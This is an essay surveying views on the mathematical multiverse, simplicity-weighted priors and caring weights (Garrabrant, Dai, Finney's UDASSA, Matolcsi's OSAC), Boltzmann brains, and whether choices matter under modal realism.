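*The Mathematical Universe* (Tegmark, 2007) assumes that a physical reality exists independently of humans. A complete description of it would have to make sense to aliens who share none of our concepts, so it couldn't rely on words like "particle". That leaves only abstract entities and the relations between them, which Tegmark calls a mathematical structure. One of his examples has two elements. We can call them 0 and 1 and say that 1 + 1 = 0, or call them "even" and "odd" and say that odd plus odd is even, and the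 structure is the same. He concludes that our universe is a mathematical structure, which is a stronger claim than that mathematics describes it.

The multiverse requires the further assumption that every mathematical structure exists physically. This would explain why our world has the equations it does, since other equations hold in other worlds. But someone could accept that our universe is a mathematical structure and still deny that all the other structures are real.

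Jürgen Schmidhuber's multiverse contains only worlds that a computer can generate. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997) describes a Great Programmer whose computer runs all of them by dovetailing, which means running one step of the first program, then a step each of the first two, then a step each of the first three, and so on. The computer therefore reaches every step of every program, even though some programs never stop. Running every world may take much less information than running ours alone. Tegmark makes the same point with numbers. Specifying a typical number with a million binary digits takes about a million bits, but a very short program can list all the numbers. He argues in *Parallel Universes* that computations are a special case of mathematical structures, so his multiverse includes Schmidhuber's.

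Tegmark later suggests that only computable structures exist, partly because this makes it easier to define a measure over them. Each of these structures has a finite description, so we could put them all in a numbered list. But the list would be infinite, and we would still have to choose how much weight to give each structure.

### The universal prior

As on Dai's location reading, the weights can't be equal, because infinitely many equal positive weights never add up to one. Even the idea of picking a world at random, with every world equally likely, leads to a contradiction. The blogger Scott Alexander shares a reader's version of this argument in *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe*. Suppose you could draw two whole numbers, with every number equally likely. If you looked at the first number, you would be certain that the second is larger, because only finitely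 many numbers are smaller than the first. But if you looked at the second number first, you would be certain that the first is larger.

Unequal weights such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do add up to one, and the universal prior assigns weights like these by program length. It makes Dai's picture of computers running on random bits more precise. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes weights of this kind as the probability that a machine's output starts with a given string when its input tape is filled by fair coin flips. If we treat a world's history as the output, its weight is

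c(w) = Σ_p 2^(−|p|)

where the sum runs over the programs p that generate w, and |p| is the length of p in bits. An n-bit program appears at the start of the tape with probability 2^(−n), so a world whose shortest program has n bits gets a weight of about 2^(−n). The total is a little less than one, because on some tapes the machine stops producing output, but we can rescale the weights.

Under the universal prior, a world with a 100-bit program gets twice the weight of one with a 101-bit program, and about a million times the weight of one with a 120-bit program. In Nesov's game, the agent should pay if the heads world has more than a hundredth of the tails world's weight. It therefore pays if the heads world's program is up to six bits longer than the tails world's, but refuses if it is seven bits longer, since seven extra bits divide the weight by 128.

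### What the choice of language changes

Matolcsi's Bigfoot example showed how much a world's weight can depend on the machine, or equivalently on the programming language. Alexander points out that a language could be designed in which the single bit 1 stands for the whole Harry Potter universe, which would then get half the weight. This looks like cheating, because the designer has put a long description of that universe into the compiler, the program that translates the language into instructions for a machine. But we can only measure the compiler's length in some other language, and if the multiverse doesn't run on any machine, there is no obvious language to use.

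The usual defence is the constant-factor theorem. Suppose language U has a k-bit interpreter for language V. Putting the interpreter in front of an n-bit program in V gives a program in U of n + k bits that generates the same world. So every world's weight in U is at least 2^(−k) times its weight in V, and k is the same for every world. This is reassuring for someone who uses the prior to make predictions. Suppose a bad choice of language makes the program for ordinary physics 1,000 bits longer than the program for some rival theory. Each time physics correctly predicts a result with certainty and the rival gives it an even chance, the weight of physics relative to the rival doubles, so 1,000 such results make up the difference.

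The theorem guarantees much less than people sometimes think, as Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction*. It limits how much two given languages can disagree about any sequence of data. But if we choose the languages after seeing the sequence, the ratio between its two weights "can be literally anything". For example, an interpreter for the Harry Potter language has to include a description of the Harry Potter universe, so the constant is as large as that description. Even for two fixed languages, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

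When payoffs aren't separable, an updateless agent can't rely on evidence to make up for a bad choice of language. In Nesov's game, a difference of seven bits can change whether the agent pays, and two sensible languages could easily differ by that much.

In *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence*, Alexander says that simpler worlds "exist more", but admits that he can't say what determines the programming language used to measure simplicity. Reading the weights as an agent's concern avoids this difficulty, because the agent can choose the language.

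### Preferences without existence

Scott Garrabrant presented his version of the concern reading in *Preferences without Existence* (2014), a LessWrong dialogue about the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. One speaker says that creatures have evolved in a simulation of the game and that one of them has worked out how to build a doomsday device. The other hopes they survive, and keeps hoping after hearing that nobody will ever learn what happens and that the simulation has been cancelled. He would care even if nobody had ever run it, because he cares about what follows from the rules. When he hears that the rules take millions of bits to describe, he still hopes the creatures survive, "but not nearly as much".

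Garrabrant denies that any world exists more than another, and he cares about worlds in proportion to their simplicity. He uses the numbers in the universal prior as degrees of concern, so he chooses the same policies as someone who treats those numbers as probabilities.

*I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (Benya, 2014) describes a world just like ours except that purple pumpkins are about to fall from the sky. Suppose this world takes 100 more bits to describe than the one without the pumpkins. Somebody with your memories lives in each, and your policy determines whether both of them wear a helmet today. Garrabrant would advise against the helmet because he cares roughly 10^30 times as much about the world where it is only a nuisance, so he doesn't need to say that the pumpkins are unlikely.

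One reader objected that Garrabrant's degrees of concern also need a finite total. Garrabrant replied that a finite mind can only consider part of the multiverse, and that he would rather have limits on his own caring than a limited measure built into reality. He thinks there may be too many worlds even to form a set. This is reasonable, but it means his weights cover only the worlds he considers.

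Garrabrant's view leaves his decisions unchanged, but that isn't much evidence for it. A reader of Benya's post pointed out that you could believe almost any strange theory about what exists and then choose degrees of concern that make your decisions normal again. Garrabrant agreed that this was not objectively different from what he was doing. He therefore needs some other reason to think that simple worlds matter more.

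### People with complicated physics

On Garrabrant's view, if one world takes 20 more bits to describe than another, it matters about a millionth as much, even if its inhabitants are just as happy. Several readers thought this was unfair to the inhabitants of complicated worlds. One said that mathematicians may well prefer elegant laws, but it makes little sense to care less about people because their physics is uglier. Another said that he should help people in complicated worlds if he can, and ought to feel bad if he doesn't.

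Dai asked how someone could care about everyone equally if there are infinitely many computations. He proposed dividing the concern among the machine's input tapes. Half goes to tapes that start with 0 and half to those that start with 1, each half is then split the same way by the second bit, and so on. Suppose the machine generates world A from every tape that starts with 010, and world B from every tape that starts with 00000. World A then gets 1/8 of the concern and world B gets 1/32, because A's program is shorter and so a larger share of the tapes produces it. Dai suggested describing this as caring about everyone equally, with more copies of people in simple worlds.

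This reply itself depends on a measure over the tapes. If we delete the first three bits of every tape that starts with 010, we get every possible tape exactly once, so there are as many tapes starting with 010 as there are tapes in total. They get an eighth of the concern only because Dai split it evenly at each step. If we instead gave 0.9 of the concern at each step to the tapes with a 0 and 0.1 to those with a 1, A would get 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081 and B would get 0.9^5, or about 0.59. B would then matter about seven times as much as A, although its program is longer.

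*A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) proves that, across all suitable universal machines, uneven splits produce exactly the same collection of priors as even ones, so an even split, which may seem more natural, doesn't restrict the result. Sterkenburg explains that the collection also includes mixtures of the computable hypotheses with almost any computable weights. Someone who gives half her concern to Harry Potter's universe could therefore correctly say that she cares equally about every tape on some machine.

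Garrabrant also thinks of his weights as equal care for all tapes, but he doesn't like to say that there are more copies of simple worlds, because the only measure he recognizes is the one he chooses. He says he is comparing two infinite clusters of worlds, not one person with a million others. We can match each world in the first cluster with a million in the second, or do the reverse, so neither cluster is objectively larger. Anyone who calls his weights fair or unfair must therefore bring in a measure of their own.

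Dai's reply answers the complaint only if two tapes that differ just in bits the machine never reads are different worlds. If they are, each person on each tape counts equally, but we count the same lives again for every change in the unread bits. If they are the same world, there is only one of each person, and people with simple physics do count for more.

Another reader tried to derive the weights by counting worlds. For any simple set of laws, we can describe a huge number of worlds that follow those laws except for one tiny event that nobody will notice, so perhaps most worlds look simple. A critic replied that a huge number of worlds also look completely disordered, and that this kind of counting fails for infinite collections. For example, we can match each even number 2k with the ten odd numbers from 20k + 1 to 20k + 19 without using any odd number twice, but we wouldn't conclude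 that odd numbers are ten times as common as even ones.

Alexander had a similar argument with the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who objected that simple worlds can't outnumber complex ones if there are infinitely many of each. Bentham's Bulldog imagined an infinite row of galaxies, each with ten billion people who are right about their situation and one who is deceived. Moving people between galaxies could make the deceived outnumber the others in every galaxy without anyone becoming deceived. In *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe*, Alexander replied that without unequal weights you would have an even chance of being the tallest person in your world, and the same chance of being the richest or the ugliest. The chance of holding none of ten such titles would then be about one in a thousand, yet most of us hold none. He concluded that anybody who believes in infinitely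 many people needs unequal weights anyway. This is a good reason to use unequal weights but not to base them on simplicity, since weights based on something else could make the tallest people just as rare.

Garrabrant may not value simplicity for its own sake. His concern for it seems to be a substitute for an objective measure over worlds, which he thinks is missing. A reader bet that if somebody proved there was an objective measure favouring simple worlds, Garrabrant would go back to caring about all worlds equally. Garrabrant answered that the objective measure would replace his own, and that he would not count simplicity twice. If he valued simplicity for its own sake, he would have no reason to stop on learning that simple worlds also exist more.

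### How much simplicity should matter

Benya also cares more about simple worlds, but by less than the universal prior requires. Benya considers a plan to act as if some things exist more than others, and to switch to Garrabrant's view only if something very disorderly happens. For example, a bell might ring and a voice might tell everyone on Earth that they live in a mathematical multiverse without a measure. The plan is silly under the universal prior, which gives worlds with such a voice hardly any weight. But it seems sensible to Benya, who thinks that if existence does come in degrees, ignoring this would be much worse than neglecting worlds with one strange event.

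Benya can't give this much weight to every strange world separately. A thousand bits can describe about 2^1000 events, so if each of the corresponding worlds got even a billionth of the simple world's weight, the total would be far greater than one. Benya could make an exception for a few events, such as meaningful announcements, but that would amount to choosing a language in which they have short descriptions. It makes more sense to compare the simple world with all the strange ones together, since the plan is to switch after any obviously disorderly event. The universal prior gives the strange worlds together far more weight than the world with the voice alone, although Garrabrant notes that they still get less than the simple world. The disagreement is therefore smaller than the example of the voice suggests. Garrabrant said his first reaction had been like Benya's, but on reflection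 he thought that maybe he did care about simplicity that much.

Matolcsi doesn't see why simplicity should have a special role. He finds it about as appealing to rank worlds by how dramatic they are and give 1/2 of his concern to the most dramatic, 1/4 to the next, and so on. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, he says it is cheating to start by caring only about simple worlds, because people find this attractive only after seeing how well simple physics works. If a voice from a burning bush told them that they lived in the most just and merciful world, full of spirits and miracles, he thinks it would be strange for them to walk away because they had already decided to care only about mathematically simple worlds.

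He gives simplicity about 0.1 per cent of his concern, a figure he admits he made up, but still lives much as Garrabrant does because he can't do much for the most dramatic worlds. He sees no dragons, and things fall in a regular way, so he could help those worlds only if, for some obscure reason, an orderly place like this were a good one to influence them from. He gives such stories a weight of 0.1 per cent, then divides it by four because they are contrived. His influence through the other 99.9 per cent of his concern is then about 0.025 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent through simplicity, so simple worlds account for four-fifths of the total. Further adjustments bring their share to about 99 per cent.

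If Matolcsi is right, our reliance on simple physics doesn't show that we care especially about simple worlds. But his observations, which include no dragons so far, don't rule out a world where dragons arrive tomorrow, and someone who loves drama might care about that world a great deal. To ignore it, Matolcsi needs weights that already favour worlds whose regularities continue.

Dai was also wary of treating the universal prior as a standard for what to care about. In a comment under Benya's post, he suggested that it looks reasonable because our brains contain a finite amount of information, so the way we distribute our concern can't differ too much from some universal prior. An agent that used such a prior would still have the wrong values from our point of view. Being close to some universal prior is also a weak constraint, since one such prior gives half its weight to Harry Potter's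 universe.

### Whether evolution could produce this concern

A reader, cousin_it, asked Garrabrant whether evolution had made us care about all possible worlds according to their simplicity, and if so, whether monkeys, fish or bacteria already did. Garrabrant answered that evolution produces minds that think in terms of simplicity in worlds where doing so works. He said that even bacteria operate on the assumption that chemistry won't change.

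According to cousin_it, this shows only that bacteria are adapted to their own environment, not to a mixture of all possible ones. Evolution works a little like updating. Even if it began with something like a simplicity prior, it has since incorporated a lot of information about this world, and a mind that used this information would be more efficient than one that started again from the prior. Garrabrant replied that he could equally say he cares only about worlds that contain him, weighted by simplicity, because his actions don't affect the others. cousin_it pointed out that the dialogue expressed a preference between two worlds that didn't contain him. Garrabrant answered that such preferences don't affect his decisions, so having them is not an evolutionary disadvantage.

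This explains why evolution wouldn't remove the concern, but not why anybody would have it. It could be a side effect. Another reader noted that simple models are easier to remember and reason with, which may be why mathematicians find them elegant. This reader thought our concern for people came separately, from our relations with other humans, and had little to do with the complexity of physics. If so, evolution may have given us a taste for simple theories and a concern for other people, and Garrabrant has combined the two by reflection. People can acquire values this way, but evolution gives the rest of us no reason to share them.

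### Complicated worlds inside simple ones

Schmidhuber's computer creates a further difficulty for anyone who gives more weight to simple worlds. The program that runs all other programs is short, so a world that consists of this computer gets a lot of weight. Because that world contains everyone with complicated physics, one of Garrabrant's readers concluded that complicated worlds must matter at least as much as this simple one.

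Garrabrant answered that a simple thing can have complicated parts, because specifying a part takes extra bits. Cole Wyeth makes a similar argument against using simplicity as a reason to believe in the mathematical multiverse. He argues that any bits saved by describing everything at once are needed again to describe where in it we are. He also thinks it is circular to call Schmidhuber's program simple, since we already measure simplicity by what is easy for a universal machine. Dai replies that on any definition of simplicity that doesn't penalize size, an infinite collection can be simpler than most of its members. But even if Dai is right, Garrabrant's answer requires weights on the places within a world as well as on worlds, which UDASSA provides.

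## Weighting places within worlds

An updateless agent that weights worlds by simplicity can still get an infinite sum. Suppose that for every whole number n there is a world with an n-bit program and 2^n inhabitants, and that each inhabitant's life is worth one unit. Each world then adds 2^(−n) × 2^n = 1 to the total, and there are infinitely many worlds. A single world with infinitely many people causes the same problem. Carrying an umbrella does infinite good to some versions of the walker and infinite harm to others, and the agent can't subtract one from the other. Accepting that infinities outweigh everything else doesn't help much. According to *On infinite ethics*, the hard problem is how to value different infinite outcomes, especially lotteries over them.

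One solution is to divide each world's weight among the places and moments in it. Write q(x | w) for the share that goes to place x in world w, where the shares in each world add up to at most one. The agent then works out

V(π) = Σ_w c(w) Σ_x q(x | w) · u(x, π)

where u(x, π) is how good things are at x under policy π. If there is a fixed limit to how good or bad things can be at any one place, V is finite however many people there are. But the shares can't all be equal in an infinite world, so some people must count for more than others who live under the same laws of physics.

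### UDASSA in two forms

UDASSA, which Dai came up with and later abandoned, bases the shares on how briefly each moment can be described. The name combines the universal distribution with the absolute self-selection assumption. The universal distribution is the universal prior applied to anything a string of bits can represent, including a moment of experience. The assumption, according to Finney's *Summary of UDASSA*, is that you should think of your present moment as randomly selected from all such moments. He takes a moment to be a slice of conscious life too short to contain any perceptible change.

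To find a moment's weight, we first represent the experience as a pattern of bits, which assumes that science will one day tell us how. The pattern then gets its weight as a world does, from all the programs that output it. Finney suspected that most of this weight comes from programs with two parts. The first part generates a world in n bits. The second is a pointer of m bits, which finds the moment in that world and copies it out. The moment's weight is then roughly

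2^(−(n + m)) = 2^(−n) × 2^(−m)

with the first factor as the weight on the world and the second as the moment's share of it.

In *Re: MGA 1*, Finney (2008) estimated that such a program might need tens of thousands of bits for a moment in a human brain, while the raw neural activity would take billions. This gives him a reason to say rocks don't think, because although we could match the moving atoms in a rock to any pattern, the pointer would have to contain the whole pattern. UDASSA also gives Garrabrant the weights he needed for Schmidhuber's computer, since a pointer to somebody in a world with complicated physics has to specify which of the computer's programs they live in.

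In the realist form of UDASSA, the weights are reality fluid. Finney held that only patterns of information exist and that the universal distribution gives each its measure. "You are more likely to be a high measure information object," he wrote, though he granted that this seems to suggest you might be a table or the number 3. He proposed comparing only patterns of roughly our own kind and complexity. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, drew bold predictions from the theory, including that there should not be vastly more aliens than humans, or vastly more people in the whole future than are alive today. He also worried about the choice of machine, because if one machine gives heads more measure and another gives tails more, they can't both correctly describe what we should expect to see. He hoped that one machine would someday prove to be the obvious standard.

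Dai explains why he gave up the theory in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. In his example, a mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer and will support your family if you correctly guess whether a fair ten-sided die landed on 0. If it did, he makes 90 more copies of you before asking, and all the copies will give the same answer. Across the ten possible results there are 100 of you, 91 of them in the world where the die shows 0, so on the self-selection assumption you should be 91 per cent confident of 0. Dai would still answer "no", because this supports his family in nine worlds out of ten. He concluded that decisions depend on the weights of the outcomes an agent can affect, not on the weight of the agent's own moment, and that the weights on outcomes can be subjective measures of how much the agent cares about them.

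One of Dai's readers replied that 91 per cent might still be the right level of confidence, because the family is paid once per world, not once per copy. This seems correct. The example shows that we can make the decision without using the 91 per cent, but it doesn't show that there is no such probability.

The caring form keeps all of UDASSA's arithmetic and drops the reality fluid. The number 2^(−(n + m)) becomes the share of the agent's concern that goes to the moment, so there is no need to claim that you are more likely to be in a place with a short pointer. But it can be harder to accept than Garrabrant's concern for simple worlds. Suppose two people lead identical lives in the same huge building, one in room 1 and the other in room 734,281. If the shortest pointers use room numbers, the second person's pointer may be 20 bits longer, and she would count for about a millionth as much.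 Garrabrant could answer the complaint about people with complicated physics by saying that he was comparing infinite clusters of worlds, but that answer doesn't apply to two people in one world who differ only in their room numbers.

### Brains formed by chance

Boltzmann brains may be a reason to accept some uneven weighting. Many scientists expect the universe to end in a heat death, after which particles drift without any order. If that state lasts forever, atoms will occasionally come together by chance as a working brain with false memories, then fall apart almost at once. There would be infinitely many of these brains and only finitely many ordinary ones. An agent that counted all brains equally would conclude that it was almost certainly a Boltzmann brain. On the concern reading, it would instead give nearly all its concern to Boltzmann brains.

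Matolcsi first thought that UDASSA solved the problem of Boltzmann brains beautifully. The waiting time for a brain of N atoms grows exponentially with N, so specifying when a particular brain appears takes about N bits. A human brain has about 10^26 atoms, and a pointer that many bits long would leave a Boltzmann brain with practically no weight compared with somebody who lives 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang.

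A reader then found a much shorter pointer, the pointer to an ordinary moment plus an instruction to find the first copy of that moment in the chaos after the heat death. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the Boltzmann copy gets about a millionth of the ordinary moment's weight, however late it appears. Matolcsi accepted the correction but thought the paradox was still largely resolved, since a millionth is small and you can do almost nothing for a brain that is about to dissolve.

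The second of these reasons is more important. As the reader pointed out, some machines have the search through the chaos built in, and a program needs extra bits to avoid it. On such a machine, the Boltzmann copy gets more weight than the original. Further observations can't correct this, because the two have the same experiences. An agent using that machine should still come in out of the rain, because its policy about rain makes a difference only where it rains.

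Matolcsi also proposes a more general repair, giving weight to distributions over moments instead of to single moments. He introduced it to deal with quantum randomness, which had troubled Finney. If a million quantum events with even odds come out in an irregular order, it takes about a million bits to point to that branch, unless a short pseudo-random number generator produces the same order. Weighting each branch by its shortest pointer therefore suggests that our history only looks random. But the rule "choose a branch at random by Born weight" is also short, and it covers all the irregular branches, so together they get a lot of weight even though each gets very little. The change is smaller than it sounds, since a universal prior can be written as a mixture of computable distributions, as Sterkenburg explains.

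For Boltzmann brains, compare two distributions. One covers the first 100 billion years evenly, and the other covers a period so long that almost every brain in it is a Boltzmann brain. Both are easy to describe, so both get a reasonable weight. But the vast majority of Boltzmann brains experience only noise. Suppose that orderly experiences like ours make up 10^(−40) of the first distribution and 10^(−1000) of the second (both figures are invented). An agent that weights the two equally and finds its own experience orderly can affect 10^960 times as much through the first, so it will act as an ordinary person would. This weighting doesn't rule out the reader's short pointer, because "copies of this ordinary moment in the later chaos" is also an easily described distribution. Matolcsi says he would rather reject that kind of reasoning by fiat.

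### Monuments and printed programs

If weight depends on descriptions, people have a reason to make themselves easier to describe. Matolcsi imagines a universe full of civilizations with different values. If there are 2^60 of them, singling one out usually takes about 60 bits, but "the civilization with the biggest golden obelisk" might take only 30. The moments of the civilization that fits this description then gain weight by a factor of 2^30, or about a billion, so it should create very good experiences around its obelisk. Every other civilization has the same incentive, so they all spend resources on obelisks. The race might be useful at first, by the theory's own standard, because it moves weight from dead rocks to living planets, but before long each civilization gains only what another loses.

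Some of the civilizations might agree to build less, or to build one obelisk together, but Matolcsi expects that others would defect. He means the obelisk as a joke, and thinks the real competition would be over something like calculating extremely late digits of π. He doesn't want to spend his resources on that, and he finds it very strange that anybody could make their lives more real by calculating digits.

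Finney described a milder case in 2008. He argued that a recording of a brain's activity might contribute vastly more to the measure of an experience than the living brain did, because the recording lasts and a pointer to it can specify the time less precisely. If an experience takes one second and its recording survives for 34 years, the recording can be read at any of about a billion seconds. This could shorten the pointer by 30 bits and multiply the weight by a billion. Finney was willing to accept this, and suggested that we might be living in stored recordings of simulations.

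A realist could say that changing measure by ordinary means isn't odd. Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, says that making more copies of a pattern gives it more measure, and most people would agree that copying a happy person affects how much happiness there is. But unlike copying, building an obelisk neither adds a life nor changes an existing one.

In Matolcsi's second objection, our universe has simple laws but will eventually run out of usable energy, so nobody can live forever. Mathematicians design a better world with unlimited time and resources, and add digital copies of people's brains to its program. This makes the program extremely long, perhaps 10^15 bits, so its world has almost no weight. Nobody can run the program in our universe, because that would take forever. Instead, people print copies of it throughout the galaxies. The immortal world then has a much shorter description: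 generate our universe, find the most common text in it, and run that text as a program. If these instructions take 1,000 bits, the world's weight has risen from about 2^(−10^15) to at least 2^(−1000), although nobody has run any of its program.

One reader wondered whether Schmidhuber's speed prior would help, since it also gives less weight to programs that run longer. Matolcsi doubts it, because doubling the running time adds a penalty of only about one bit. Aliens who lived when the universe was half its present age would have a one-bit advantage over us, which we could easily make up for by building a bigger obelisk.

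### Refusing to play

Realists must either accept these results or find a different measure, because they can't change how much reality fluid something has by disapproving of it. Someone who uses the same numbers as caring weights can reject the results. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi says that whatever he eventually decides to care about will have some kind of "no shenanigans" clause. If a civilization builds the biggest obelisk, he agrees that its moments have become easier to describe, but that doesn't matter to him. He doesn't feel obliged to make his moral theories mathematically elegant.

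This avoids both objections, but part of the formula's appeal was that it settled how much each moment counts, at least for a given machine. The clause doesn't tell us which descriptions are shenanigans. For example, it doesn't settle whether Finney's recording should count for more because it lasts, or whether people in a capital city should count for more than villagers because a capital is easier to point to. Matolcsi also still relies on short descriptions to deal with Boltzmann brains, so he has to accept them in that case while rejecting them in these. He worries that he could keep adjusting his weights until a puzzle came out the way he wanted. He would like to know whether other people who think through new puzzles in his framework reach the same answers, which would be a good test.

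A less arbitrary clause would require that no weight depend on what anybody does. In the formula for V, the agent's policy is supposed to change how good things are at each place while the weights stay fixed. The obelisk works by changing a place's share, q(x | w), and the printed program works by changing another world's weight, c(w), so the clause would exclude both. An agent could follow it by, for example, locating moments with coordinates, such as the time since the Big Bang, and never with landmarks. But the clause would also prevent an agent from giving extra weight to places with intelligent life, since people's choices affect which places those are. Matolcsi wants to give such places extra weight, so he can't adopt it. He says only that he is averse to putting much weight on distributions that depend on human activity.

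### Matolcsi's alternative

His own framework, OSAC, replaces the single formula with a weighted list of distributions over worlds and the moments in them, which he chooses as he chooses his other values. If a_i is the weight on distribution i, the agent maximizes

V(π) = Σ_i a_i · U_i(π)

where U_i(π) measures how well things go in that distribution and can't exceed one. Matolcsi's example is a distribution that covers all of space and time but gives each moment 1 per cent less weight for every billion years after the Big Bang. About half its weight falls in the first 69 billion years. Suppose he puts 2 per cent of his concern on it. If a policy raises the joyful share of the distribution from 0.002 to 0.003, it adds 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002 to V. Filling everything with joy would earn the full 2 per cent.

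The cap matters when he learns something surprising about the size of the world. If he learns that there are a hundred times as many stars as he thought, the distribution still counts for 2 per cent, not 200. If he learns that he can affect only a negligible part of it, even together with everybody whose decisions correlate with his, he gives up on that 2 per cent and looks for ways to affect the other distributions. One of his readers observed that the cap doesn't depend on treating weights as concern. An agent uncertain between several moral theories could also limit each one's influence on its decisions and get the same protection against infinite stakes.

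Matolcsi generally gives broad distributions more weight than narrow ones or ones he himself considers peculiar. If he splits a distribution into two narrower ones, their weights should add up to less than the weight of the original.

If all the distributions are fixed in advance, the list is another way of writing a single caring weight. Multiplying each distribution by a_i and adding the results gives one number for every moment, as in the formula with c(w) and q(x | w). Matolcsi pictured the distributions as members of a parliament who bargain, but he couldn't find a case in which this added anything. The list differs from a single weight only when a distribution depends on what people do. For example, an agent that cares about the average life in inhabited places can improve its score by helping those who live there or by changing which places are inhabited.

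### How observations shift his influence

Matolcsi initially gives 0.1 per cent of his concern to mathematically simple worlds and nearly all the rest to distributions he calls "mystical", which favour, for example, the most dramatic, the best or the worst worlds. By the calculation given earlier, their share of his influence falls to a fifth once he sees an orderly world.

That result hardly depends on the 0.1 per cent, which he made up. If his initial concern for simplicity is s, the direct influence is s and the indirect influence, after his penalty for contrived stories, is (1 − s) × s × 1/4. Dividing both by s leaves 1 and (1 − s)/4, so the mystical share is 20 per cent if s is 0.1 per cent and still about 18 per cent if s is 10 per cent. The result depends instead on the assumption that s appears in both terms. The indirect route works only if, say, a deity in a dramatic world takes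 an interest in people with simple physics, and Matolcsi assumes that this is as likely to matter as simplicity matters to him. When a reader asked why the two quantities should be related, Matolcsi replied that both depend on how weird it is to attach special value to simple physics. That suggests some connection, but not equality. If the deities' concern for simple physics were ten times his, the mystical share would be 2.5/3.5, or about 71 per cent.

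Two further adjustments reduce the mystical share from 20 per cent to about 1. First, Matolcsi thinks he lives at a crucial time and can therefore do far more for simple worlds than a 13th-century peasant could. He is less clearly better placed than the peasant to impress a deity, so the mystical share falls to about 10 per cent. Second, he knows little about what any of these deities would want. There are thousands of equally good stories to choose from, so most of his efforts on the deities' behalf would achieve nothing, and the share falls to about 1 per cent. The only uses he can think of for it are becoming wiser and more virtuous, and perhaps calling his grandparents a bit more often.

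He makes a similar calculation for existing religions, again starting from 20 per cent. He divides by 100 because a god who mostly hides but sends a few prophets is a very specific story. He divides by 5 because most religions give him less influence over the distant future, and by 3 because they leave out much of what he cares about. This leaves a little over 0.01 per cent. Since value is capped in every distribution, a religion that promises infinite rewards gets no more than this.

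### Updating by another name

This looks very much like updating, and one reader asked Matolcsi what kind of update it could be if there were no probabilities to change. He answered with a policy of getting a sword if you have seen a lot of dragons and not bothering if you haven't. This policy does well in worlds with and without dragons. When he sees no dragons, he follows the part of the policy for that case, and what he cares about stays the same.

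The arithmetic is nevertheless the same as Bayes' rule in ordinary cases. Let a_i be the weight of distribution i, r_i the share of it in which somebody makes the agent's observation, and s_i how much good an act can do in a typical place of that kind. If the act has no effects elsewhere, the agent's influence through distribution i is a_i × r_i × s_i. Suppose there are two distributions, a dramatic one with a weight of 0.9 and a simple one with a weight of 0.1. An orderly experience like ours occurs in a thousandth of the first and everywhere in the second. If the stakes s_i are equal, the influences are in the ratio 0.0009 to 0.1, so about 99 per cent of the agent's influence goes through the simple distribution. A Bayesian who began with credences of 0.9 and 0.1 would likewise end up about 99 per cent confident of the simple one.

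Matolcsi's figures also include the stakes, which a Bayesian would keep separate from the probabilities. His last two adjustments concern how much good he can do and whether he knows how to do it, and neither is evidence about what kind of world he is in. A Bayesian with the same numbers could say that there is a 20 per cent chance of something mystical going on, but that it is hardly worth acting on. Matolcsi's 1 per cent combines these two judgments, and we could not separate them from his choices alone.

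The two approaches recommend different acts when payoffs are not separable. Suppose a being in the dramatic distribution can predict the agent's choice. If the agent gives up one percentage point of the simple distribution's value, the being will raise the dramatic distribution's value by one percentage point, in places where nobody has orderly experiences. By the original weights, the agent gains 0.9 × 0.01 and loses 0.1 × 0.01, so it should accept. An agent that has updated on its orderly experience gives those places no weight and refuses.

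## Whether choices matter if every outcome happens

If all possible worlds exist, everything that can happen happens somewhere, including whatever a person decides against. This seems to make it pointless to pull a drowning child out of a lake, and there are three arguments for this conclusion.

The fixed-set argument says that nobody can make the whole collection of worlds better or worse, because the worlds and what happens in each of them could not have been different. The counterpart argument says that if you save a drowning child, someone very like you in a world very like yours lets a child drown, and if you walk past, some such counterpart saves one. The infinite-total argument says that if there are already infinitely many happy lives, one more leaves the total unchanged.

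Ordinary physics may raise the same problem. In *Every History*, Knutzen considers an infinite space filled with matter, where particles start out in random arrangements. Every finite history that the laws of physics allow then occurs in some region, including one in which Gavrilo Princip doesn't shoot the archduke and the First World War never happens. If you help a woman, and two-thirds of your duplicates elsewhere help her duplicates, Knutzen thinks the laws of physics explain this ratio, rather than your choice. Knutzen calls choices "self-locating rather than world-determining", meaning that they only settle which history you are in.

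### Adams, Lewis and Heller

Philosophers have mostly discussed these arguments in connection with David Lewis's modal realism, the view that all possible worlds exist as fully as ours and have no causal contact with each other. On this view, "actual" only means "in this world", much as "here" means "in this place". Robert Adams objected in *Theories of Actuality* (1974) that we don't really think it bad when evils occur in a merely possible world, but we strongly disapprove of anyone who makes them actual. He doubted that Lewis could give an ethically satisfying account of what is wrong with bringing about evils in our world if they will occur in some world anyway.

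Lewis replied in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986) that our moral aims concern our own lives and our own world. The set of all worlds is fixed, and *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can* (Cresswell 2005) quotes him as saying, "It is futile to want the entire system of worlds to satisfy a condition". Similarly, someone who buys a lottery ticket knows that somebody will win and wants to be the winner. Lewis called our moral aims "egocentric", which *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan 2021) takes to include concern for one's family, country or planet. He admitted that his theory makes trouble for utilitarians who want to maximize the good across all worlds, but he thought that even an ethics limited to our own world was "far too universalistic".

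Knutzen draws a similar conclusion about infinite space. Principles about promoting value need to be limited to value "around here", which could still cover everything we can physically affect. Knutzen also points out that some reasons don't depend on totals. For example, people have a right not to be tortured, however many others are tortured in distant regions.

Mark Heller revived the objection in 2003 with a case that Cresswell describes. Roz can save a child drowning on Earth, and Lisa can save one drowning on a distant planet. Their brains are in identical states, and each woman's choice begins with the spin of an electron. The electrons are linked so that they always have opposite spins, so exactly one of the women will save a child. Heller thinks Roz may have no clear obligation to be the one. He argues that modal realism puts everybody in Roz's position, and since it is obviously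 wrong to let a child drown, he concludes that modal realism is false.

Cresswell replies that on Lewis's theory, "my counterpart saves the child in another world" means only "I might have saved the child", which is a reason to blame me rather than excuse me. He thinks Heller treats other worlds as remote parts of the actual one, and grants that if they were, they would have the moral consequences Heller describes.

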